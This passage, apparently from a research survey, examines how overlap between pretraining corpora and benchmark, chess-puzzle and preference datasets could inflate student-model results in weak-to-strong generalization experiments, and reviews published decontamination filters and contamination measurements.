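The researchers then measured how much overlap there was and whether it mattered. Their rule was much stricter than Meta's, in that a single matching run anywhere in an item was enough to make it "dirty". For BoolQ they used 13-word runs, and these were the results on the validation split:

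| BoolQ questions | Number | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,270 | 76.0% |
| Dirty | 1,955 | 75.8% |
| Clean | 1,315 | 76.3% |

About 60% of the items overlapped with GPT-3's training data, but GPT-3 did no better on them than on the clean items. With 1,315 clean items, the standard error is only about 1.2 points, so this result is firmer evidence than Meta's estimate for Llama 3. It rules out a large benefit from the overlap, but not a small one.

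Most of the overlap was probably in BoolQ's passages. The researchers based each benchmark's run length on the length of its shortest items, up to a maximum of 13 words. BoolQ's run length was 13, and most of its questions are too short to have produced that value, so the items must have included the passages. Very few matching runs could have fallen entirely within such short questions.

OpenAI's researchers also inspected matches for three other reading-comprehension datasets, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, after the search flagged more than 90% of each. In every overlap they inspected, the corpus contained the source text but not the question-and-answer pairs. For DROP, they confirmed that none of the matching documents contained its questions or answers.

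BoolQ was not one of the inspected datasets, but like them it pairs a short question with a longer passage. The inspection makes it more likely that Llama 3's 96% is also mostly source-text exposure, but it isn't conclusive because Meta collected its corpus several years later, when copies of BoolQ had had more time to spread.

Inspection confirmed that GPT-3's training corpus contained 132 of the 273 pronoun puzzles in the Winograd benchmark, though in a different format from the one OpenAI used for testing. GPT-3's accuracy was 2.6% lower on the remaining puzzles than on the full set.

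The results for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, were harder to interpret. The search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3's accuracy was 3 points lower on the clean ones than on the whole set. But OpenAI found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorize, and therefore suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier. The same reasoning could apply to Llama 3, whose estimated gains on PIQA hardly vary between the 8B and 405B models.

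### Larger models gain more from contamination

Singh and colleagues tested these methods more systematically, with access to the training data of two model families. One was Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The other was Pythia, which was trained on an open corpus, The Pile, in three sizes from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. Their 13 benchmarks include HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa from the original weak-to-strong study, but not BoolQ, SciQ or CosmosQA.

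The study compared four ways of scoring overlap. Two add up all the short runs of text that match, as Meta's method does, and a third does the same but can allow small differences in wording. The fourth counts only the longest match, so that common phrases scattered across unrelated documents don't give an item a high score. Of 91 combinations of model and benchmark, the longest-match method found a significant gain in 54, while the others found one in 33 to 37.

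The longest-match method would not solve the problem with BoolQ, because the Wikipedia passage alone would produce a long match. It works better on multiple-choice questions without a passage. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues appended the correct option to the question before searching, so a match that spans both is good evidence that the training data included the answer.

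For 8 of the 13 benchmarks, more than half of the items on average were marked as contaminated in the Llama 1 corpus. The largest Llama model had estimated gains from contamination of 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval, which contains programming problems. Its gains on HellaSwag and PIQA were at least 10 points. For the Pythia models, significant gains were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

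Overlap did not always raise scores. The methods flagged up to about half of Social IQa as contaminated, but none of the seven models had a significant gain on it. A high contamination figure is therefore weak evidence that a student model has an advantage on that dataset.

On benchmarks with room for improvement, larger models gained more from contamination than smaller ones did. This is the most important finding for weak-to-strong experiments because it supports the earlier suggestion that a student could benefit from items that did little for its smaller supervisor, even if both models had the same pretraining data.

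The HellaSwag gains may be smaller in weak-to-strong experiments, however. Singh and colleagues took the ending to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. A model that had seen a phrase from the correct ending in an unrelated document could assign that ending a higher probability, and the researchers question whether this should count as contamination. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment instead learns to classify each ending as right or wrong, so familiar phrases would probably help it less.

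These estimates are all correlational. Measuring the effect directly would require training two models that differ only in whether the benchmark is in their training corpus. This is expensive, and Singh and colleagues note that the main study to pretrain models this way used only small ones, with 124 million parameters.

### Labelled datasets added on purpose

An instruction collection consists of existing labelled datasets whose items have been rewritten as requests followed by the correct answers. For example, a passage about the lighthouse at Carrick Head would appear with the question of whether anyone lives there and the answer "no". FLAN, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, includes BoolQ and CosmosQA. Its 2023 expansion drew on P3, a similar collection that includes SciQ.

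Developers originally used such collections to finetune models after pretraining, but some now include them in the pretraining data. Pretraining on them would expose a student model to answers in almost the same format as the weak-to-strong task.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data, so its use of FLAN is easy to trace. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 included FLAN in the mid-training of its OLMo 2 models, a stage after the main part of pretraining that uses a smaller amount of higher-quality text.

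FLAN contributes 17 billion tokens to the pool of mid-training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, reports that FLAN makes up 16.7% of the 100-billion-token mixture and 11.3% of the 300-billion-token mixture. In the larger mixture, the model trains on all of FLAN twice. Another Ai2 model, OLMoE-1B-7B-0125, trained on the same 100-billion-token mixture, as its developers report in *OLMoE* (2024).

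Ai2 first filtered FLAN, removing any document that shared 10% or more of its n-grams with a training, validation or test item from any task in Ai2's evaluation suite. This filter is strict because it covers all three splits and because an overlapping Wikipedia passage would be enough to exclude a document.

The filter probably removed BoolQ. The OLMo 2 researchers evaluated their models on nine multiple-choice tasks from OLMES, Ai2's standard test suite, and *OLMoE* reports BoolQ scores alongside other tasks of this kind. But neither paper's benchmark tables include SciQ or CosmosQA. If the portion of FLAN that Ai2 used contained items from those two datasets, the filter would have left them in, with their answers, unless they overlapped with another task.

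The filter seems to have worked for the tasks it covered. Ai2 compared two mid-training mixtures, one of which added FLAN and question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums. The model's average score on the OLMES multiple-choice tasks was 75.2 without the additions and 74.2 with them. Leaked answers to these tasks should have raised the score. But the mixtures also differed in their proportions of other text, and Ai2 did not test unfiltered FLAN.

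Ai2 also included the training split of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, in several of its trial mixtures. This is normal practice, but it makes GSM8K a poor choice for weak-to-strong experiments with any model trained on that split.

For its next models, Ai2 reused the FLAN data as 5% of the mid-training mixture and built a new filter, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The filter removes matches to any split of the benchmarks in Ai2's evaluation software, because Ai2 sometimes tests models on training splits to get a larger sample. Ai2 applied the filter to mid-training and to a later stage that drew on the same data, citing evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

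The first version of this filter failed on DROP because DROP consists of short questions about longer passages. The revised version checks the question, answer and passage separately. It relies mainly on the question, and uses the answer and passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited. This kind of search would be much more informative about BoolQ than Meta's coverage score, because a passage alone would not produce a match.

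One Ai2 model, OLMo-7B, has served as a student. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it and Pythia-6.9B in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study how weak-to-strong generalization develops during pretraining. They trained both models on preference comparisons, not on BoolQ, SciQ or CosmosQA.

The FLAN data probably doesn't affect their results, because they used the original OLMo, which Ai2 pretrained on its Dolma corpus (*OLMo*, 2024). *Dolma* (2024) lists the corpus's contents as web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic text, with no mention of instruction data. OLMo 2's FLAN data came from Dolma 1.7, a later release.

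Meta says it left the training sets of commonly used benchmarks out of the data for Llama 3's final stage of pretraining, so that it could measure how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks. Deliberate inclusion is therefore less of a concern for EleutherAI's Llama 3 student than for OLMo 2. But the statement covers only the final stage, and SciQ and CosmosQA may not have been on Meta's list of common benchmarks.

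### What a 2026 filter removes

The most detailed recent account of decontamination is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi describes six open-corpus models. The paper lists three ways benchmark items can enter a corpus: web pages quote them, developers generate synthetic data from them, and public datasets include them. The team adapted the filter that Ai2 built for Olmo 3.

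The filter splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. It then works in four steps:

1. It looks in each training document for any run of eight tokens from the item.
2. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token.
3. It scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs than to common ones and requiring a closer match for short items.
4. It removes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

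The score covers every part of an item, so a document that copies the whole item scores higher than one that copies only the question. A document that contains only the question may therefore stay in the corpus when one that also contains the answer would be removed.

The researchers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Some of the 18 have several parts, so the full list has 27 entries, none of which is BoolQ, SciQ or CosmosQA. Any copies of those three datasets in the corpus would have stayed there, except where a document also matched one of the 18 benchmarks.

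For GSM8K and for ARC, a set of science exam questions, the researchers counted only matches to the test split, so they left copies of the training questions in the corpus, along with any answers. Users of K2-Horizon can have some confidence in its ARC test score, but the check would not protect the items used to train the student in a weak-to-strong experiment on ARC.

The filter removed 88,625 documents. Even in the worst-affected dataset, which contains reasoning and instruction-following examples, only 0.026% of documents matched. Most of the matches were near-exact copies, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two popular tests of general knowledge, accounted for 84.6% of them.

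ARC also turned up often, with test questions from its easier half matching 4,516 documents and those from its harder half matching 3,818. Like OpenbookQA, ARC gives a rough idea of how often SciQ might appear, but both are more popular than SciQ and have probably been copied more often.

These low rates are not very reassuring for a student model, because a handful of documents could contain an entire dataset like SciQ, which has 13,679 questions. The important figure is how many of the dataset's items appear in the corpus, and a count of affected documents does not show this.

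K2-Horizon's developers acknowledge that their filter cannot find paraphrases or translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers tried to catch these too. They shortlisted training samples that resembled questions from 30 benchmarks, then had a language model judge each pair of sample and question. They removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 1,808 benchmark questions.

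However, Nvidia applied this process to post-training data. Burns and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained, so a cleaner post-training set makes no difference to them.

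## Chess puzzles and the games they come from

OpenAI has disclosed very little about GPT-4's pretraining data, but Burns and colleagues report that it included chess games written as lists of moves, limited to players rated 1800 or higher. The puzzles in their experiment came from games played on the chess site Lichess, and each prompt was the list of moves leading up to the puzzle. The student could therefore have seen some of these games in pretraining, including the moves that solve the puzzles.

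Nobody seems to have published a count of the puzzles this affects, for GPT-4 or any other student model. But specialized chess models can solve most puzzles that weren't in their training data, so a high score doesn't have to come from memorization.

### How Lichess makes a puzzle

Lichess lets anyone download the rated games played on its site, almost 8 billion of them by June 2026. The files use Portable Game Notation (PGN), which lists the moves in order. According to a reply that SimpleChess1337 received on the Lichess forum, the site's puzzle generator also takes these files as input, so the source game of every puzzle is public.

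Lichess made its current set of about 6 million puzzles by going through 600 million games that already had computer analysis. It re-analysed the interesting positions with Stockfish, a free chess engine. A puzzle typically starts just after one player has made a mistake, and the solver has to find the other player's best reply. Any other move must be considerably worse, except that when several moves give checkmate immediately, the puzzle may accept any of them.

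One of the site's sample puzzles comes from a game in which Black escaped a check on move 17 by moving the king from e8 to d7. White could then force checkmate in two moves, starting with a bishop check on e6 (Be6+). The puzzle file gives the position before Black's king move, the solution, a difficulty rating of 1760 and a link to the game. It doesn't include the move White played in the game.

The file also leaves out the game's earlier moves. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes a puzzle dataset that omits them too, storing each position as a grid of pieces. Burns and colleagues used these puzzles but wanted prompts in GPT-4's pretraining format, so they must have taken the earlier moves from the game records. For the sample puzzle, the prompt would be each side's first 17 moves followed by "18.", and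 the correct answer would be "Be6+".

### What a student could have seen

A complete chess game contains the whole prompt of the puzzle taken from it, unlike a Wikipedia passage, which doesn't contain the BoolQ question someone later wrote about it. A corpus that includes the full game therefore gives at least question exposure, and also answer exposure if White played the right move.

| What the corpus contains | Level of exposure | What a model might remember |
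|---|---|---|
| The game, cut off before the puzzle position | source text | the opening moves |
| The full game, in which White missed Be6+ | question | a wrong move |
| The full game, in which White played Be6+ | answer | the solution |
| The puzzle's entry in the public file | answer | the solution, in other notation |
| A web page showing the position and its solution | answer | the solution |

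Question exposure could lower a student's score here. A model that had memorized the game would continue with White's mistake.

The puzzle file would probably help the student less than a game in which White found the solution. The file describes the board with a string of letters and numbers and writes the bishop move as "a2e6". To use the memorized file, the student would have to recognize that the moves listed in its prompt lead to the same position.

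Computer comments can also reveal the answer. A sample from another Lichess collection of games includes comments such as "Blunder. Re4 was best." A comment like this on White's 18th move would give the solution even if White had missed it. About 6% of the ordinary rated games include numerical evaluations, which can show that a move was bad but don't name a better one. Burns and colleagues show only moves in their example prompts and don't say whether the pretraining games had comments.

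### What the rating filter excludes

The 1800 limit removes games between weaker players, but Lichess also seems to avoid such games when it makes puzzles. In AnyMoney's forum thread *How to get a chess puzzle made from your game?*, one user puts the minimum rating at about 1600 and another points to the generator's source code. Someone else disagrees, having seen puzzles from games between players rated barely 1200. In another thread, *Does Lichess not create puzzles from low elo games?*, the original poster recalls no source game rated below about 1700 and says most were rated much higher. These are only users' impressions, but they suggest that most source games would pass OpenAI's filter.

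Some Lichess puzzles certainly come from games involving players rated above 1800. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* page lists 783,611 puzzles, about 13% of the total, from the games of titled players such as grandmasters, who are nearly always rated well above 1800.

The filter doesn't remove easy puzzles. A puzzle's rating depends on how often people solve it, and it can be much lower than the ratings of the players in the source game. *Analysing the 125,262 puzzles in the lichess puzzle set* (2018) found no strong correlation between puzzle ratings and player ratings in an older set. The two example puzzles that Burns and colleagues print are rated 695 and 2253.

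The filter probably raises the share of remaining games that include the puzzle's solution, because stronger players find more of the solutions. Players also find easy solutions more often than hard ones, so a model that relied partly on memory would do better on easy puzzles, just as a model that relied on skill would.

A filter on players' ratings might not exclude the puzzle file or web pages that discuss a position. Burns and colleagues don't say where OpenAI got its games, and this is the largest uncertainty. If OpenAI used a database of tournament games, the corpus might contain very few of the puzzles' source games, but if it used everything Lichess had published from players rated above 1800, the corpus would contain most of the source games played before OpenAI collected the data.

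### The results fit both skill and memory

Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles to train the weak supervisor, 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing. They scored only the first move, so Be6+ alone would count as a correct answer to the sample puzzle. A random guess is right half the time in the language tasks but much less often in chess, where a position usually offers dozens of legal moves.

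With the smallest supervisors, students recovered almost none of the performance gap. With supervisors closer to their own size, they could recover more than 40%. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern in the language tasks.

The researchers also gave the prompts to models with no finetuning on puzzles. These models were a strong baseline, and the larger ones did better. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below an untuned model of the same size, so training on the supervisor's labels had made them worse.

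Chess skill would explain this. To predict the moves of players rated above 1800, a model has to learn what good moves look like, and a larger model can learn more. Training the larger model to copy a much weaker player could then lower its score.

Memorization would also explain this. An untuned model that had memorized a puzzle's source game would continue the game, and would be right whenever the player had found the solution. Larger models would have memorized more games. Finetuning on a weak supervisor's moves would then teach the model to copy the supervisor instead of continuing the game.

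Comparing puzzles from games played before and after OpenAI collected the corpus could separate the two explanations. The model cannot have memorized the later games, so lower accuracy on equally hard puzzles from those games would suggest memorization. A second test could count how often the model repeats the original player's exact mistake on puzzles that player got wrong. A model trained on human play would sometimes make the same mistake without having memorized the game, so this test would also need later games for comparison.

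The trend with student size is weak evidence against memory as the main cause of weak-to-strong generalization in chess. The largest students recovered a smaller share of the gap than smaller students did. If students were correcting their supervisors by recalling solutions, the largest would be expected to recover the most, because they can memorize the most. However, larger students also had a higher ceiling and so a wider gap to close.

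### How much overlap there might be

How many test puzzles a model could answer by remembering their source games depends on three things:

share answered from memory = (share of source games in the corpus) × (share of those in which the player found the solution) × (share of those that the model remembers)

Suppose a student model's pretraining corpus contains half of the games the puzzles come from, the players found the solution in 60% of those games, and the model remembers 5% of the games in which they found it. The model could then answer 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the puzzles from memory. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for a student model.

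The closest measurement is in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024). The Google DeepMind researchers trained chess models on positions from 10 million Lichess games and tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

Their largest model solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every move right. Memorizing the overlapping positions could account for at most 1.33 points of that score, so the model had learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles. But it had trained on Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move, whereas the games in GPT-4's training data recorded only the moves people played, which are a much poorer guide to the best move.

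Ruoss and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, the moves leading up to each puzzle. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles. OpenAI has not published this model's training data either, so its score could partly reflect memorized games.

The 1.33% figure is a poor estimate for GPT-4, because the overlap depends on how many games the corpus contains. By the end of February 2023, Lichess had published about 4.2 billion rated games, so 10 million was about 0.24% of them. A corpus with all 4.2 billion would contain the source game of every puzzle made by then.

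If the puzzles' source games were spread evenly over the database, only about 0.24% of them would have been in the training sample. Most of the overlap therefore probably came from positions that had occurred in more than one game, as early positions often do. When Ruoss and colleagues took ordinary games from a different month, 14.7% of the positions were also in the training data, most of them from the opening.

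Shared openings would also distort a search based on n-gram overlap. In the older set of Lichess puzzles, half occurred before move 23, so a well-known opening could make up much of a prompt, which would then partly match thousands of unrelated games. A useful search would look for the complete list of moves or the final position. It would also have to ignore the clock times between moves, which Lichess has included since April 2017, because they would prevent an exact match.

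Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model pretrained on Lichess games from 2022 and then trained on Lichess puzzles. The researchers discarded every pretraining game that passed through a position in the puzzle training or test sets. This removed the source games and other games that reached the same position by a different route. A weak-to-strong experiment would need the same filtering for the supervisor's puzzles, the student's puzzles and the test puzzles.

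Outsiders could also measure the overlap in a small version of OpenAI's setup. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), researchers pretrained models of up to 160 million parameters on Lichess games, then used puzzles from a collection hosted by EleutherAI. They wrote the puzzles as lists of moves, following Burns and colleagues. Both datasets are public, so anyone could count how many of the puzzles' source games were in the pretraining data and how often the player had found the solution.

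### Learning from similar puzzles

Removing the test positions from the training data leaves in similar puzzles, which can help a model a great deal on the test. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a very small, 25-million-parameter language model on 13.3 million positions from Lichess puzzles. Tang removed all the test positions from the training data, but the model still found a correct move in 81.7% of positions on a test of checkmates in one, two or three moves.

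Tang attributes this to pattern-matching rather than an understanding of chess. In weak-to-strong experiments, a student whose pretraining corpus included the puzzle file could therefore do better even on puzzles outside the file.

Tang also tested two general language models with 3 billion parameters, both trained on the open RedPajama corpus. They gave a correct move in only 1.2% and 0.7% of the positions, and most of their answers were not legal moves. If RedPajama contains Lichess puzzles and their solutions, these models did not retain them in a form they could use on this test. But they are much smaller than GPT-4, whose developers included chess games in its pretraining data.

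ChessGPT is one of these models with further training on chess games, puzzles and websites. Its base version found a correct move in 27.9% of the positions. Some of the test puzzles may have been in that extra training data, but the model evidently could not recall most of the solutions.

### Tests on new and altered positions

Researchers who cannot search a model's corpus can test the model on positions that are unlikely to be there. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions. The common positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of master games. To create the unfamiliar positions, the researchers played ten random moves for each side and discarded any resulting position found in that database. For the last set, they placed pieces on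 the board at random.

Each move's score is how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, with an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table shows the results for two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
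| Common | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Random | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

More reasoning helped, but play was still much worse in random positions than in common ones. With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 11.7 hundredths of a pawn in common positions and 298.8 in random ones.

Part of the decline may reflect harder positions. A specialized chess engine that had learned only by playing itself, and so could not have memorized human games, also had average losses that ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the sets. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position.

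These results show that the models depend on familiar kinds of positions, but they provide little evidence about whether a student remembers a particular puzzle. Each common position had occurred at least 1,000 times, whereas a typical puzzle position may have occurred in only one game. Puzzle positions also come from real play, so they look much more natural than randomly placed pieces.

Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, tested models on the same positions under ordinary and atomic rules. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the pieces next to it. They chose 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess would be a serious mistake under atomic rules. The moves that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose reduced their chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. This is good evidence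 that the models carry over habits from ordinary chess, but a model could have those habits without remembering any of the 200 positions.

Newly made puzzles offer a cleaner test. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that appear in no other source. To generate them, Epoch AI played the first six moves for each side at random, let Stockfish continue at varying levels of skill, and kept positions in which the player to move had missed the only good move. At the benchmark's release in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. The two best of five human players each solved 75% of a sample of 20.

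Subtracting these scores from results on Lichess puzzles would not isolate the effect of memory, because Epoch AI made its puzzles harder by removing many of the obvious captures and gave models a description of the board instead of the preceding moves. A fair comparison would use old and new puzzles of the same difficulty in the same format.

The same method could produce enough puzzles for a whole weak-to-strong experiment. Epoch AI got about one usable position from every five simulated games, so matching the 105,000 puzzles that Burns and colleagues used would take roughly 525,000 games. If researchers simulated the games after the student's pretraining, the pretraining corpus could not contain those games or the puzzle entries made from them.

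## Preference datasets

The third task Burns and colleagues tested was predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Students recovered much less of the performance gap on this task than on the language datasets. The labels were unpublished OpenAI data, so students had probably never seen them. This pattern would be expected if remembered answers had inflated the results on public datasets, but other differences between the tasks could also explain it.

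Later studies use public preference datasets, which could be in a student's pretraining corpus. Most of the direct evidence about these datasets concerns finetuning rather than pretraining.

### What a preference item contains

A preference item has a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred response. For example, a prompt might ask how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper. One response recommends cold water, the other recommends a hot wash, and the label marks the cold-water response as preferred.

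Developers use these items to train reward models, which give each response a score. Burns and colleagues turned the two scores into a probability that the labeler preferred the second response:

p = σ(score of response 2 − score of response 1)

The function σ turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 2 into about 88%.

The parts of an item can enter a pretraining corpus separately. Someone may have asked about the coffee stain on a forum, and both pieces of advice may be on the web, while the label exists only in the dataset. A corpus that contains the prompt and both responses but not the label gives question exposure. Answer exposure requires the label or equivalent information, such as each response's vote count.

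Seeing even one response from a pair in pretraining, without its label, could help a student predict which response is preferred. Suppose people wrote most of a dataset's preferred responses and posted them online, while a model wrote the others specially for the dataset. A student could then score well by choosing the more familiar response.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons

Burns and colleagues used a mixture of datasets that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. The labels are unlikely to be on the web. Some of the prompts and replies could be, but outsiders can't check because they don't have the text.

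Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

In a further experiment, the researchers finetuned the student to predict the text of the dialogues and replies, without the labels, before training it on the supervisor's labels. They included the replies that people had ranked worst, so the text alone should not have shown which replies people preferred. The extra finetuning raised the recovered gap by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model received the same finetuning, and the recovered gap also rose when the supervisor received it.

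In effect, this step deliberately gave the student question exposure. The result suggests that a preference dataset's text can help a student even without its labels. However, the student read this text all together just before the task, which probably has a larger effect than reading it scattered through a pretraining corpus. The benefit may also have come from practice with chatbot dialogues in general, in which case other dialogues would also have worked.

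Burns and colleagues also caution that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student may have learned from better examples than it could produce itself. They compare this to pretraining leakage and suggest that future work use only replies from weaker models.

### Where the public datasets come from

The table compares four public datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset included in OpenAI's weak-to-strong code. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the origins of HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). TL;DR is a set of summary comparisons from OpenAI, and UltraFeedback is a large set of comparisons labelled by AI.

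| Dataset | Published | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 2020 | Reddit posts | short summaries, mostly by models | human evaluators |
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | crowd workers' messages to a chatbot | Anthropic models | the same crowd workers |
| SHP | 2022–23 | Reddit questions and instructions | Reddit comments | votes and posting times |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | existing datasets | various language models | GPT-4 |

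HH-RLHF's conversations were new, so a corpus collected before April 2022 could not contain its prompts, responses or labels. The Reddit posts in TL;DR were already online, but the human judgements of the summaries were not.

SHP is different because all of its parts come from Reddit. In SHP, the preferred comment in a pair is the one with more votes, provided it had not been visible for longer. An archived Reddit page that shows both comments with their votes and times is therefore enough to work out the label. A corpus could expose a student model to SHP's labels in this way without containing the dataset.

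### What the students could have seen

Meta's OPT models cannot have been pretrained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, because both datasets were published after OPT's pretraining data was collected. Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT students on HH-RLHF in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. *OPT* (2022) lists the pretraining data as three datasets from an earlier model, part of The Pile and an archive of Reddit discussions. According to the summary in *Dolma*, the most recent part was news up to September 2021.

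OPT may have seen some of the Reddit posts in TL;DR. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes the Reddit archive as running through July 2019. The TL;DR comparisons came out in 2020, and very little of OPT's corpus other than the news is recent enough to contain them.

OPT's developers kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit discussion, so their Reddit data would contain at most one of the two competing replies in an SHP item. If popular comments tend to start longer chains, the reply they kept would more often be the preferred one. The model could then partly infer the label by recognizing that reply, even though the Reddit data would lack the other one.

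Tao and Li used the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, to label HH-RLHF comparisons for OPT students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The students' replies were about as good as those of models trained on the human labels, and sometimes better. OPT had not seen HH-RLHF in pretraining, so weak labels can evidently work well even when students have not already seen the answers.

The researchers got similar results with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma students, which came out after HH-RLHF and could have been trained on it. But the researchers measured quality with a separate reward model, not by agreement with the human labels, so a student that had memorized those labels would not necessarily have scored higher. For the same reason, their results cannot be compared directly with the 10% that Burns and colleagues reported.

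The same is true of a follow-up by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. On HH-RLHF, students trained only on the 30% of comparisons about which the weak model was most confident did better than students trained on the human labels. This result is an average over an OPT student, which could not have seen the dataset, and a Qwen student, which could have.

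Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, scored students against the dataset labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced one of their datasets, HelpSteer3, in May 2025, too late for it to be in the pretraining data of their Llama 3.1 student. The table shows results for ordinary weak-to-strong training on three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The gap is the difference between the supervisor and the ceiling, calculated here from the published gains and percentages.

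| Dataset | Llama: student's gain (points) | Llama: gap (points) | Llama: gap recovered | Qwen: student's gain (points) | Qwen: gap (points) | Qwen: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 3.13 | 3.2 | 99% | 0.45 | 0.3 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.4 | 73% | −0.41 | 0.5 | −89% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 5.3 | 32% | −3.06 | 3.5 | −88% |

The Llama student recovered the smallest share of the gap on HelpSteer3, the one dataset it could not have seen in pretraining. Its gain in points was almost the same as on UltraFeedback, but the gap was more than twice as wide, so the lower percentage is not clear evidence of an effect of exposure. The Qwen student did about equally badly on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, although UltraFeedback had been public for much longer. Its 173% recovery on HH-RLHF means little because the gap was only about a quarter of a point.

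The Llama student was also the Instruct version, which Meta had already finetuned to follow instructions and match human preferences. That finetuning could have included public preference data even if the pretraining corpus contained none. Pretrained-only models, like those Burns and colleagues used, do not have this problem.

### Prompts shared with benchmarks

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, searched public preference datasets for overlap with RewardBench, a reward-model test with about 3,000 prompts. They checked two widely used datasets and two versions of their own dataset, using a script from RewardBench's maintainers that looks for matching runs of 7 to 13 words or tokens.

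| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, after filtering | 460 | 445 |

Preference 700K includes HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, but the counts don't show how many matches came from each. The search covered only prompts, so it cannot show whether the datasets contained RewardBench's responses or labels.

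The overlap did not seem to raise scores. When Liu and colleagues retrained their two reward models on the filtered data, the average scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. They suspect that many of the removed comparisons reflected different preferences from those RewardBench measures.

These are finetuning datasets, but one of them may contain evidence about a student's earlier training. Most of the matches in the original Skywork data came from about 5,000 prompts that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had generated. The model wrote each prompt after being given only the marker that comes before a user's message. RewardBench's maintainers suspected that the model had been trained on the matching prompts.

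If so, the smaller Llama 3.1 model that Le and colleagues used as a student may have been trained on them too. But some RewardBench prompts come from older datasets such as Alpaca, a popular instruction collection, so Llama need not have been trained on RewardBench itself. The matches also cannot show whether the prompts were in Llama's pretraining data or its later finetuning data.

UltraFeedback shares prompts with TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the developers of Tülu 3, a set of finetuned models, found this overlap by searching for shared 8-token sequences. This finding also concerns finetuning data, but it matters for pretraining because TruthfulQA is two years older than UltraFeedback. A pretraining corpus that predates UltraFeedback could still contain some of its prompts, along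 with TruthfulQA's correct answers. A student that had memorized those answers could more easily tell which response was true, even without having seen GPT-4's label.

A student could also learn a labeler's habits without seeing any of the dataset's items. *HelpSteer3-Preference* criticizes RewardBench for using GPT-4 to decide which response is correct for some prompts, because this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4, so a student pretrained on many of GPT-4's other judgements might predict those labels unusually well.

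None of these searches covered a pretraining corpus, so they don't show whether developers have added preference datasets to pretraining, including its last stage. The instruction collections that some developers add at that stage usually give one correct answer rather than two responses to choose between. A developer that added HH-RLHF in its original form would train the student on both responses in every comparison, with the preferred one marked.

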